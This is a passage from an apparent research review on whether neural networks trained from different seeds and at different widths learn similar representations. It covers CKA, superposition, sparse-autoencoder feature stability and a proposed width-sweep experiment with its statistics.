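Models that are close enough under the new distance must have similar representations. If the distance is at most ε and the final layer has M dimensions, the dissimilarity of the representations is at most 2Mε. A dissimilarity of 1 means that the representations have nothing in common, so the bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for two dimensions and about 0.0007 for 768. The distance between the two CIFAR-10 networks was about 1.55, so the bound doesn't limit how dissimilar their representations can be. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) proves a related bound using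 the models' raw scores for each label, before they become probabilities.

### What training selects

The second and third premises of the capacity-limit explanation can therefore be true, but whether they hold for trained networks depends on which of the many possible solutions training produces.

Guth and colleagues followed the weights of a scattering network during training on CIFAR-10. Training mainly strengthened the weights along a few directions and hardly changed the units' positions relative to one another. The random initial weights could almost be recovered from the final ones. Training had therefore kept some randomness that the task didn't need, which strict minimum-norm selection would have removed. This randomness need not make wide networks differ, because it comes from the same distribution in every network and averages out across many units.

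Spare capacity can make networks less alike only if training develops it differently across seeds. Block structure is an example, since one network strongly amplified blue backgrounds and another white ones. Like network D's unit for small things, such a component can dominate the Gram matrix while contributing little to the output.

Theory doesn't yet predict when this will happen in realistic networks. Even in the small nonlinear networks that Grant and colleagues trained on XOR, similarity did not simply rise or fall with width or with the size of the initial weights. Greater width allows networks to learn different representations, but whether they do depends on their initialization and training objective.

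## Evidence from individual features

The capacity and universality explanations differ mainly on individual features, especially on whether the extra features in wider networks match across random seeds. A whole-layer score such as CKA can't show which features two networks share. Many partial overlaps can give the same score as a few exact ones, and weak features unique to one network may barely affect it.

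Interpretability researchers usually treat a feature as a property of the input, such as a curve in an image or whether a word is singular or plural, that a network represents by a direction in its activation space. Sometimes that direction corresponds to a single unit, but often it combines many.

### Five features in two dimensions

A layer with two units has room for only two directions at right angles, but it can store more than two features if their directions overlap (superposition). Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed this with small networks that compress a list of feature values x into fewer activations h and then try to recover it:

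h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction for feature i, and b is a list of adjustable offsets. The loss multiplies each feature's squared error by that feature's importance.

When a network has two units for five features, the number of features it stores depends on how often they are active. When they are always active, the network stores the two most important at right angles and drops the other three. When all five are equally important and each is active on only 5% of inputs, the network stores them all, with their directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

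The pentagon works because rare features seldom interfere with each other. If only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, and every direction has length one, reading along direction 1 gives 1. The two neighbouring directions, 72° away, give 0.31, and the other two, 144° away, give −0.81, which the ReLU turns into zero. A slightly negative offset reduces the false readings of 0.31. If each feature is active 5% of the time, about 90% of the inputs with any active feature have only one. If all five were equally active at once, their directions would cancel out and the layer's activations would be zero.

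Elhage and colleagues measure the fraction of a dimension that a feature receives by

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)².

Each of the pentagon's five features uses 1/(1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²), or 0.4, of a dimension, so together they use exactly two dimensions.

### Which features get a dimension

When features differ in importance, some may get a whole dimension while others share or get nothing. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, calculated the best allocation for a related toy network, which computes a weighted sum of squared features. They use the same measure of a feature's share and show that the shares can't add up to more than the layer's width. In the best allocation, every feature with a partial share would reduce the loss equally if it got slightly more. The share of a feature with importance vᵢ is

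Cᵢ = (k − 1)/(k − 3) × vᵢ/λ − 2/(k − 3),

with values below 0 raised to 0 and values above 1 lowered to 1. Here k is the kurtosis, which is higher for features that are active more rarely, and λ takes whatever value makes the shares add up to the width.

Suppose five features have importances 8, 4, 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5, and each is active at a fixed strength on one input in 13. The kurtosis is then 13, and the formula becomes 1.2vᵢ/λ − 0.2.

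| Units in the layer | Importance 8 | Importance 4 | Importance 2.5 | Importance 1.5 | Importance 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.675 | 0.325 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the features were each active on at least a third of inputs, none would share a dimension, and a two-unit layer would store only the top two.

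In this model, the data and task determine how important each feature is, so the ranking of features is the same for every seed. Narrow networks have room for only the highest-ranked features, so they store the same ones. The extra features that wider networks store also match between seeds, so the model explains why small networks are similar but does not predict that large networks will differ. This assumes that training finds the best allocation and that the features clearly differ in importance. If many features are almost equally important, the ones a network stores could depend on the seed.

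### The same features in a different arrangement

Two networks can represent the same features but arrange them differently. There are 12 ways to order five features around a pentagon, ignoring rotations and reflections, and all of them work equally well if the features are equally important and equally rare.

Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, proved how this affects CKA. If features are independent and have equal variance, and there are many test inputs, linear CKA depends only on the overlaps between feature directions:

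CKA ≈ Σᵢⱼ GᵢⱼG′ᵢⱼ / (‖G‖ ‖G′‖), where G = WᵀW.

For two pentagons, the formula reduces to the number of neighbouring pairs they share, divided by five. The orders 1-2-3-4-5 and 1-2-3-5-4 share three pairs, so their CKA is 0.6. The orders 1-2-3-4-5 and 1-3-5-2-4 share none, so their CKA is 0, even though both networks store the same five features.

The average over all 12 orders is 0.5. Two networks that each store two features at right angles, with only one feature in common, also have a CKA of 0.5, so the score alone can't distinguish networks that share all their features from networks that share half.

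If two networks pack the same n features into m dimensions at random, their expected CKA is roughly m/(m + n), so widening the layer raises CKA even though the networks already share every feature. With 1,000 features, expected CKA is about 0.09 for 100 units and 0.33 for 500. Shuffling the inputs would not correct for this, because the networks really are related. Liu and colleagues also found in simulations that two networks with only some features in common can score higher than two with identical features, if the second pair packs its features more tightly.

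Tight capacity limits can thus make networks represent the same features while lowering their measured similarity. Random packing is the worst case, however, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that networks with similar built-in biases may pack features in similar ways. The small convolutional networks in Re-Align's winning set had high CKA, but many are wide enough that they may not have had to pack their features tightly.

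### Matching units across seeds

Matching units one by one avoids the averaging in CKA. When Li and colleagues did this with their four image classifiers, average correlations were highest in the first convolutional layer and lowest in the fourth. They concluded that networks share a core of features and that each also learns some rare ones that others lack. The result didn't depend much on using correlation. Matching by mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relationships, left seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer unchanged.

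But a unit without a counterpart doesn't prove that a feature is missing, because the other network may spread that feature over several units. In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) calculated that if a unit in one network represents a single feature and the best-matching unit in the other mixes n independent features equally, their correlation is 1/√n, or 0.58 for three features and 0.32 for ten. A correlation near 0.3, like those of the worst pairs in the first layer, could therefore mean that the second network lacks the feature or that it mixes the feature with nine others.

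Units match even less often in language models. In 2024, Gurnee and colleagues used 100 million tokens (word fragments) of text to compare GPT-2 models trained from five random seeds. They reported in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* that only 1% to 5% of units consistently responded to the same inputs as a unit in the other models. Most of the matching units had a clear interpretation.

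The low figure is weaker evidence for private features than it appears, because superposition could produce the same result. If most GPT-2 units mix several features, and the mixtures depend on the seed, few units will match even if the models share every feature. The figure does show that individual units are a poor basis for comparing these models.

### Networks that learn group operations

In small mathematical tasks, it can be clear which features would work. One such task is a group operation, which combines two elements into a third, as in adding hours on a clock or following one shuffle of a set of objects with another. For *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda trained small networks of different architectures on several groups and worked out how the networks solved the task.

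The networks consistently learnt the same general method. They assigned each group element a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices corresponded to combining their elements, then selected the element whose matrix matched the product. Most groups have several suitable families of matrices, and training runs varied in which families the network learnt and in what order.

A network can represent the hours of a seven-hour clock as positions on a circle, with each hour one, two or three sevenths of a full turn after the last. Each choice gives every hour its own position and lets the network add hours by adding rotations. But if one network uses one seventh and another uses two sevenths, the CKA similarity between their representations is 0.

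The mathematics of the task thus determines which features are possible, and the seed determines which of them a network learns. This supports a weaker form of the universal-features explanation, in which networks draw on the same possible features but need not learn the same ones. It also suggests that limited capacity could make networks *less* alike. Two narrow networks might each learn a different rotation, whereas two networks wide enough to learn all three could match completely, if training uses the extra width.

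### Matching after undoing superposition

If superposition hides features that networks share, the networks should look more similar once researchers separate the features. They usually do this with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that expands a layer's activations into a longer list of features and then reconstructs the activations from that list. Only a few features are active at once. Each feature has its own direction in the original layer, and these directions form the SAE's dictionary.

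Longon and colleagues tested this on toy networks with 64 known features, each active 10% of the time. For each layer size (8, 16 or 32 units), they trained two networks from different random seeds. Even for features that both networks represented, almost no unit's mixture of features correlated above 0.5 with that of any unit in the other network. Replacing the units with SAE features sharply raised the matching score in the 16- and 32-unit layers.

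At 8 units, it lowered the score. Longon and colleagues suspect that the two smallest networks had few features in common, since the overlap grew with size and both 32-unit networks represented nearly all 64 features. This is evidence against the idea that tight limits force networks to make the same choices, but it is weak because there was only one pair of networks at each size and the most important feature mattered only about nine times as much as the least important.

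The results for real image networks were mostly similar. Longon and colleagues trained pairs of ResNet-50s and ViT-B/16 transformers on ImageNet from different seeds. SAE features matched better than units at both transformer layers they tested and at the deep ResNet layer, but worse at the intermediate ResNet layer. They suggest that features in the intermediate layer overlap less, so the SAE's errors outweigh its benefits. This explanation is plausible. However, nobody knows the true features of these networks, so the better matches at the other layers could also arise because the SAEs construct features that the networks don't use.

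Liu and colleagues report a similar gain for pairs of the vision models DINO and CLIP. In most comparisons, SAE features from one model predicted the other's activations better than the first model's raw activations did. However, they trained the two SAEs jointly, partly to reconstruct each model's activations from the other model's features. This weakens the result as evidence of common features, because the training directly rewarded performance on a task close to the final test.

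### SAE features that recur between seeds

Like the networks they analyze, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are trained from random seeds, so two SAEs trained on the same layer of the same network can find different features. Researchers usually count two features as a match if the cosine similarity of their directions is at least 0.7, where 1 means the directions are identical and 0 means they are at right angles. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained pairs of SAEs on a Gemini model that turns text into lists of 3,072 numbers.

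| Features in the dictionary | Features matched between seeds | Share matched |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 3,564 | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 17,856 | 54.5% |

Small dictionaries are more consistent in other work too. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) found an average match of 93.3% for dictionaries with only 15 features, compared with the roughly 30% reported for some large ones.

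The share of common features in the table falls as the dictionary gets wider. The dictionary is the tool used to analyse the Gemini model, and the model itself stayed the same throughout. The table is therefore not evidence for the capacity-limit prediction that wider networks have more private features.

The number of matched features also rose 38-fold as their share fell. To explain this, Peng and colleagues propose that the model has a fixed set of basic features, and that larger dictionaries recover more of them, starting with the most common. Consistent with this, about 70% of the features in a 4,096-feature dictionary had a match in every larger dictionary they trained, up to 131,072 features, and more common features were generally more likely to recur. If many rare features occur about equally often, two large dictionaries might fill their remaining places with different ones.

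The training settings may also explain part of the fall, because the largest of the three dictionaries allowed 64 active features per input and the other two allowed only 32. The number of active features can have a large effect. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) compared several types of SAE on one layer of GPT-2. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of active features for a small Pythia model.

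| Network | Type of SAE | Active features per input | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | ReLU | 62 | 81.0% |
| GPT-2 | TopK | 32 | 61.9% |
| GPT-2 | TopK | 80 | 49.9% |
| Pythia-70M | TopK | 64 | 64.2% |
| Pythia-70M | TopK | 128 | 55.7% |
| Pythia-70M | TopK | 256 | 3.4% |

A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each input, while a ReLU SAE uses a penalty to keep most features inactive. A GPT-2 feature counts as "stable" if it recurred in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and a Pythia feature if it recurred in both other SAEs. The figures for the two networks are therefore not directly comparable, but within each network only the SAE changed. In the least stable case, 69% of the features never became active, and only about 16% of the rest were stable.

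### Why a feature may fail to recur

An SAE can miss a feature that is present in every network. Gerasimov and colleagues demonstrated this with artificial data containing 100 known features in 32 dimensions. They gave 80 features generic directions and placed the other 20 in a single plane. SAEs from different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly. The features in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time, because each SAE divided the plane differently.

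The unstable features of GPT-2 may have a similar cause. Individually they rarely recurred, but they occupied much the same low-dimensional regions in every SAE. Li and colleagues reported a similar pattern for units in 2015, with different networks learning common low-dimensional regions but different individual directions within them. An SAE feature without a match may therefore reflect an arbitrary choice of directions within a common region.

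The stability of features depends on the network as well as on the SAE. When Gerasimov and colleagues applied the same method to a GPT-2 with random weights, few features remained stable. In the trained network, stable features also accounted for most of what the SAE contributed to reconstructing activations and predicting text. Unstable features more often responded to superficial patterns such as fragments of words.

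Changing how the SAE is trained can reduce the instability. Training for longer lowered the share of features that almost never recurred, but that share levelled off at about 8%. *Aligned Training* (2026) describes a different training method that made dictionaries for the language model Gemma 2 more consistent between seeds.

Lim and colleagues looked for properties that predict whether a feature will recur. The best single predictor was crowding, measured as the average cosine similarity between a feature and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Given one stable and one unstable feature, the stable one was more crowded 82% of the time. Activation frequency was a much weaker predictor, at 61%.

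They had expected isolated features to match more often, because every SAE would have to find an isolated feature but could divide a crowded region in many ways. Features in crowded regions might have matched more often only because they had more neighbours to match by accident. To test this, Lim and colleagues compared when the features were active. Matched features had a median correlation of 0.90, while a feature and its second-best match had at most 0.03, so the matches were mostly genuine.

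This result also appears to conflict with the toy models, in which the most important features get uncrowded directions of their own, but those models assume that features are independent. In a language model, related features may have similar directions because they share a component. Peng and colleagues suggest, for example, that features for different places in San Francisco cluster together because each includes a component for the city. A crowded region may therefore contain important, related features rather than unrelated ones packed together for lack of space.

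A close match in direction doesn't guarantee that two features have the same effect. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tested whether the effect of removing a feature carried over to its match in another SAE. Of 512 matched pairs, 54, 230 and 356 passed in three settings. No pair passed when the matches were shuffled, so the successes were not due to chance. Still, counting matches by direction alone could greatly overstate agreement. A plausible description doesn't show that a feature is real either. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several standard tests.

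### Features common to different networks

Comparing SAEs of two networks tests for universal features more directly than comparing two SAEs of one network. Peng and colleagues compared Gemini with a Llama-based Nemotron model, using SAEs with 131,072 features each. Directions in different networks can't be compared directly, so they matched features by how closely their responses to the same texts correlated. About 11,000 pairs had a correlation of at least 0.7, and about 27,000 had at least 0.5. The shared features included ones for trade tariffs, comments in code and species of milkvetch.

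Limited capacity can't easily explain such specific matches, since both models had room for more than the essentials. The matches are good evidence that different networks can learn the same detailed features from text. But the 11,000 pairs are only about 8% of each dictionary, and it is unclear how many of the remaining features are unique to one model. At 32,768 features, two SAEs trained on the *same* model already disagreed on almost half, so much of the disagreement between the two models could come from the SAEs.

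## How to design an experiment that could decide

A width sweep can show whether the features that extra width adds also appear in networks trained from other seeds, if it separates the effect of width from the effects of training speed, architecture and biases in similarity scores. The protocol below uses image classifiers, which take little enough compute to train hundreds of times, but most of it would also work for language models.

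### Which networks to train

1. *One architecture at five widths.* Train ResNet-18s with 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512 channels in the last stage, and scale the earlier stages in proportion. Use muP so that features develop at about the same rate at every width. A short pilot should confirm that the narrowest networks perform clearly worse than the widest, and that the widest have almost stopped improving with width. Otherwise the sweep might cover only one side of a peak in similarity.
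2. *Ten seeds per width.* Let the seed set both the initial weights and the order of the images, since separately trained networks usually differ in both.
3. *Three training sets.* The main networks see each of the five million images in CIFAR-5m once. A second group sees 50,000 of those images 100 times each. A third sees five million images made by cropping and recolouring the same 50,000. All three groups make the same number of updates with layers of the same size, so the amount and variety of data change while width does not.
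4. *A single bottleneck.* Take the 512-channel network and insert one layer of 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 channels between two residual blocks, where no shortcut connection can carry information around it. Then compare the wide layers that follow, which are the same size in every network. If limited capacity makes networks alike, a tighter bottleneck should increase similarity until accuracy suffers.
5. *A second architecture.* Train vision transformers at the same five widths. If ResNets agree only with other ResNets, the architecture may be responsible for what they share.
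6. *Regular checkpoints.* Save every network during training, including its initial weights, which serve as an untrained control.

With ten seeds per condition, this comes to 250 training runs.

Varying only the amount of training data would not decide the question. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared language models trained separately on different languages. CKA between them rose steadily as the training text grew from 5 to 1,000 megabytes, while scores from shuffled data stayed near zero. Both explanations allow for this rise, because more data uses up spare capacity and also leaves fewer representations that work. Testing whether the amount of data changes the effect of width is more informative. If spare capacity makes networks diverge, similarity should start to fall at a greater width when there is more data.

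### Equal training and equal loss

Wide networks often reach a given loss in fewer updates, so comparing networks after the same number of updates mixes the effect of width with the effect of competence. A small network's last checkpoint also may not be its best. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied language models of five sizes, with ten seeds each, and found that accuracy fell between about 10,000 and 100,000 updates at every size except the largest.

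The remedy is to compare the networks a second time at equal loss, using the first checkpoint at which each network reaches a target loss. The target is chosen in the pilot so that even the narrowest networks can reach it. This comparison has the opposite weakness, because it uses wide networks from early in training, perhaps before they learn the features that distinguish them. A trend that appears in both comparisons is therefore more convincing than one that appears in only one.

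The experimenter should also report every network that misses the target. Dropping them could make the narrow networks look more alike, as probably happened in the width experiment by Nielsen and colleagues. Mutlu chose the layers to compare and the matching rule in advance, and reported the four of 20 pairs that failed the rule. The matched pairs still disagreed on about 3% of test images, so it is worth recording both the loss and how often predictions differ.

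### Choosing the similarity measures

Researchers have tested similarity measures on networks with known differences. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, looked for measures that respond only to changes that matter. They took the last layer of BERT, a language model, and deleted its principal components, starting with the weakest. They counted a change as detectable once the difference between the altered layer and the original exceeded the typical difference between two networks with different seeds.

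CKA reached this threshold only after 97% of the components were deleted. By then, the accuracy of a simple sentence-sentiment classifier using the layer had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. Weighted canonical correlation reached the threshold at about 55%, but it was too sensitive to the random seed. It rated the seventh layers of two BERT models with different seeds as less similar to each other than a seventh layer is to any other layer of its own model. Procrustes distance, the mismatch left after the best rotation, was a reasonable compromise and reached the threshold at about 85%.

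*Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (Bo, Soni and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 vision models to see whether those with similar representations also behaved similarly on 20 sets of images.

| Measure | Correlation with similarity of behaviour |
|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 |
| Representational similarity analysis | 0.53 |
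| Linear prediction of one network from the other | 0.30 |
| Canonical correlation | 0.22 |

Bo and colleagues compared models that differ greatly, such as trained and untrained ones, and left differences between seeds for future work. A width sweep depends on detecting those smaller differences, which measures may be much worse at. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) compared 24 measures on six tests, using image, language and graph networks. No measure was best overall. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity, which is closely related to mKNN, ranked first for vision.

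For ResNet-18s trained on 100 ImageNet classes, both CKA and Jaccard similarity perfectly separated networks trained on true labels from those trained on random ones. But when only the seed differed, their scores correlated at just 0.30 and 0.36 with how closely the networks' predictions matched. The benchmarks therefore give little reason to trust these measures for comparing networks that differ only in seed, which is the comparison that matters most here. The low correlations don't prove that the measures failed, though, since networks can differ internally without behaving differently.

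No single measure is reliable on its own, so the experiment should report debiased CKA, mKNN and Procrustes distance, with calibrated scores for each. Procrustes distance needs calibration as much as CKA does. When Gröger and colleagues calibrated Procrustes distance on their language and vision models, its correlation with capability fell from 0.89 to 0.39.

The experimenter should choose the layers before seeing any results, for example the ends of the last three stages, and compare each layer only with its counterpart. Averaging each channel over all image positions keeps the number of dimensions equal to the number of channels. With 20,000 test images, the null baseline of ordinary CKA is then at most about 0.025, even for 512 independent channels.

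### Testing the features that width adds

The central test is to remove from a wide network's activations everything that narrow networks also represent, then check whether another wide network can predict the rest. Let A and B be the activations of two 512-channel networks with different seeds, and let N be the concatenated activations of all ten 32-channel networks. N includes all ten because a feature that only some narrow networks learn would otherwise count as something the wide networks add.

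1. On 8,000 images, fit the best linear prediction of A from N, and of B from N. Subtract these predictions to get the remainders E_A and E_B.
2. On another 8,000 images, fit a linear map M that predicts E_A from E_B, with a penalty on large weights.
3. On the last 4,000 images, calculate R² = 1 − ‖E_A − E_B M‖² / ‖E_A‖².

An R² near 1 means the added features match between seeds, and an R² near 0 means they are private or B represents them in a form a linear map cannot recover. Using separate images for steps 2 and 3 prevents width from inflating the score. If step 3 reused the images from step 2, 512 unrelated channels could appear to explain about 6% of the variance (512/8,000).

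Linear prediction did poorly in the benchmark by Bo and colleagues, partly because it is so flexible that trained networks could predict the activations of untrained ones. The experimenter should therefore repeat the calculation with an untrained network in place of B. Only prediction accuracy above this baseline is evidence of common *learnt* features.

Several cheaper measurements help to interpret the result:

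- *Similarity by principal component.* Predict each of A's components from B separately, so that weak components count as much as strong ones. *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* (2024) makes a similar comparison by rank, but treats the similarity between two seeds as the maximum possible. Here that similarity is the quantity in dispute, so the maximum has to come from elsewhere.
- *Narrow and wide networks.* Predict the narrow networks from the wide ones and the reverse. If the wide networks predict the narrow ones poorly, the narrow ones may have learnt distorted versions of the same features.
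- *Images from one class.* Repeat everything on 20,000 images of a single class, which removes the contrasts between class means.
- *Deletion.* Remove the added features from a wide network's activations and measure the change in its loss. This shows whether the network uses them.

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) have already measured how often individual features recur across 162 existing models in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*. They reduced each model's table of image similarities to 50 dimensions, such as "animals" or "food", and matched the dimensions one to one between models. After a correction based on shuffled images, the dimensions' scores for agreement between models ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. The median agreement between independent runs of the same model was 0.84, so even the most widely shared dimensions fell well short of the attainable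 level. Random noise, raw pixels and untrained networks all scored close to zero.

Model size did not explain which models had more common dimensions. That counts against a simple capacity-limit explanation. However, the models also differed in architecture, data and training objective, and 50 dimensions per model may be too few to capture the weak features that a wide network adds.

### A control with known features

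If the added features seem private, the method may have missed a match. A positive control, in which the experimenter knows the right answer, can test for this. One option is to train "student" networks of all five widths to reproduce the outputs of a fixed "teacher" network with 100 hidden units, then check whether the analysis finds the teacher's features in every student. Failure to find them would be ambiguous, though, because the students could match the teacher's outputs without learning its features.

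Planting features avoids this problem. The experimenter can compute extra features from the images with small random networks and mix them into the recorded activations of the wide networks. Some of these features go to every seed and others to only one, so that the private share of the planted variance is 0%, 25%, 50% or 100%. The analysis should recover these shares. The R² for the planted features given to every seed also provides the missing maximum for the real features.

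Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, show that a method that seems sensible can do badly on such a test. They fitted 20 vision models to millions of human judgements about which of three pictures was the odd one out. Each model then generated artificial judgements, and all 20 were compared on how well they predicted them. Even with millions of judgements, the model that had generated the data predicted it best less than 80% of the time, because the fitting was flexible enough for the wrong model to imitate the right one.

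### Ten networks, not 45 pairs

Ten networks form 45 pairs, but the 45 scores are not independent. Each pair shares a network with 16 others, so one unusual network affects nine scores. In *PolyPythias*, for example, two of the ten largest models had sudden jumps in training loss and ended with unusual accuracy.

A simple model of the score for networks i and j is

sᵢⱼ = m + aᵢ + aⱼ + eᵢⱼ,

where m is the true average, aᵢ is how typical network i is, and eᵢⱼ is specific to the pair. If a and e have standard deviations σₐ and σₑ, the average over all pairs of n networks has variance

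4σₐ²/n + 2σₑ²/(n(n − 1)).

The first term usually dominates, and it depends on the number of networks, not the number of pairs. Suppose σₐ is 0.02 and σₑ is 0.01. With ten networks, the standard error of the average is 0.013. Treating the 45 pairs as independent would give 0.0045, just over a third of that. *FlowGenesis* (2026), which compares networks that grow during training, averages each network's scores first. This is better, but treating the ten averages in our example as independent would still give only 0.006, because each of the 45 scores contributes to two averages.

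Economists and political scientists have the same problem with data on pairs of countries. *Inference with Dyadic Data* (2015) analyses a standard error that allows correlation between pairs that share a member and assumes that all other pairs are uncorrelated. *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data* (Aronow, Samii and Assenova, 2013) also addresses this problem. For a width sweep, it is simpler to leave out each of the ten networks in turn, recalculate the average from the remaining 36 pairs, and calculate the standard error from the variation in the ten results. Resampling networks at random also works, but it will sometimes draw the same network twice, and the experimenter must discard the perfect score from comparing that network with itself.

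*ReSi* marks a correlation of 0.29 among ten networks as significant at the 5% level, which is about the threshold for 45 independent pairs. Ten networks do form 45 pairs, but the pairs aren't independent because each network appears in nine of them. If Klabunde and colleagues treated them as independent, some of the weaker correlations in their tests between seeds may be due to chance.

This is also why 10 seeds are a sensible minimum. Going from 10 to 20 raises the number of pairs from 45 to 190 but reduces the standard error by only about 30%. These calculations don't account for the choice of test images, which all the networks share, so the experimenter should repeat the analysis on a second set of images.

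### An example with invented numbers

Suppose the main sweep of five widths and ten seeds gives 45 scores per width. The numbers below are invented. The last three columns give the R² for the features that each width adds to those of the 32-channel networks. Outcomes 1 and 2 are two possible results.

| Width | Debiased CKA between seeds | Predicted from another seed, outcome 1 | Predicted from another seed, outcome 2 | Predicted from an untrained network |
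|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.87 | – | – | – |
| 64 | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.21 |
| 128 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.22 |
| 256 | 0.89 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| 512 | 0.89 | 0.24 | 0.80 | 0.24 |

CKA rises by an average of 0.005 for each doubling of width. With a standard error of 0.013 at each width, the standard error of this slope is 0.004, so the rise could easily be chance. Treating pairs as independent would shrink the slope's standard error to 0.0014 and make the rise look highly significant. An experiment of this size has at least an 80% chance of detecting a change in CKA of about 0.045 or more between the narrowest and widest networks.

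The added features are far more informative. Suppose that planted features common to every seed reach an R² of 0.90 in the positive control. The share of the attainable agreement is then

(R² from another seed − R² from an untrained network) / (0.90 − R² from an untrained network).

At width 512, this share is (0.24 − 0.24)/(0.90 − 0.24), or 0, in outcome 1 and (0.80 − 0.24)/(0.90 − 0.24), or 0.85, in outcome 2. The first would favour capacity limits and the second universal features, although CKA is the same in both. The experimenter could decide in advance that a share below 0.25 counts as mostly private and one above 0.75 as mostly common, to avoid choosing a convenient interpretation afterwards. Those cut-offs are arbitrary, and a result between them would support a mixed explanation.

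### What each result would mean

| Pattern | Gains | Loses | Remaining escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity falls with width and the added features are private | Capacity limits | Universal features | The added features may have no effect on the output, or another training method might remove them |
| Similarity rises or stays flat and the added features match between seeds | Universal features | Capacity limits | Even the widest networks may have had no spare capacity |
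| CKA rises but the added features are private | Capacity limits | Claims of convergence based on CKA alone | The features may match in a way that linear prediction misses |
| Similarity rises and then falls, with the peak at a greater width when there is more data | A mixed explanation | Both simple explanations | The networks before the peak may differ only because they are undertrained |
| Similarity rises at equal training but not at equal loss | Convergence through competence | A direct effect of width | Equal loss may stop wide networks too early |
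| Networks agree between seeds but not between architectures | An explanation based on architecture | The strong form of universal features | One architecture may need more width or data to learn the same features |
| Similarity falls, but not once the most extreme images are left out | Neither | Capacity limits, if the fall was its main support | The extreme images may reveal a real difference in a few features |
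| Trained networks agree no more than untrained ones | Neither | Both, as accounts of learnt similarity | Training may replace inherited similarity with an equal amount of learnt similarity |
| The analysis does not recover the planted features | Neither | Neither | The experiment cannot decide until the method works |

The objection in the first row is the hardest to rule out. Theiss and colleagues proved that a wide network can hold features that change its Gram matrix but not its output. If deleting the added features leaves the loss unchanged, defenders of universal features could reasonably say that the networks share all the features they use. A further test would be to retrain the widest networks with stronger weight decay. If the features unique to each network disappear and accuracy doesn't fall, then spare capacity made the differences possible, but the training method determined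 whether they appeared.

Testing the escape in the third row requires a more flexible predictor than the linear map M, such as a small neural network. More flexibility also makes false matches easier, so the untrained and planted controls would have to pass again. Matching individual SAE features is a poor substitute because different runs can divide the same group of directions into different features, as Shi and colleagues note. Predicting the whole remainder, as step 2 does, avoids this problem.

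More than one row can apply at once. For example, similarity might fall in the middle layers and rise in the final one, and the conclusions would then differ by layer.

### How close published studies come

None of the published studies covered here meets the whole protocol. The small experiment by Nielsen and colleagues comes closest, with five widths and 20 seeds, but its two-dimensional representation left little room for private features.

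The earlier CIFAR-10 sweeps used realistic images and five to ten seeds per width, but none used muP or tested whether the added features matched between seeds. Vyas and colleagues used muP and much more data, but they averaged over seeds in their main comparison of Gram matrices.

*PolyPythias* is the best resource for making progress without new training. Van der Wal and colleagues released 154 checkpoints for nearly every run, including the initial weights, at five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. They used simple classifiers to test what linguistic information each model contained, but did not compare Gram matrices between seeds. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) measured convergence between seeds in these models, but used only five of the ten seeds to save computation.

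The two largest of the five models are deeper as well as wider, so comparing all five would not isolate the effect of width. The three smallest all have six layers, with widths of 128, 256 and 512, so researchers could run the added-features test on them now. The test's main weakness would be that even the largest of the three is small for 300 billion word fragments of training text and may have no spare capacity. If the added features matched between seeds, supporters of capacity limits could say that the models were too small to diverge. Private features would be harder to explain away, since they would have appeared even in models with little spare capacity.
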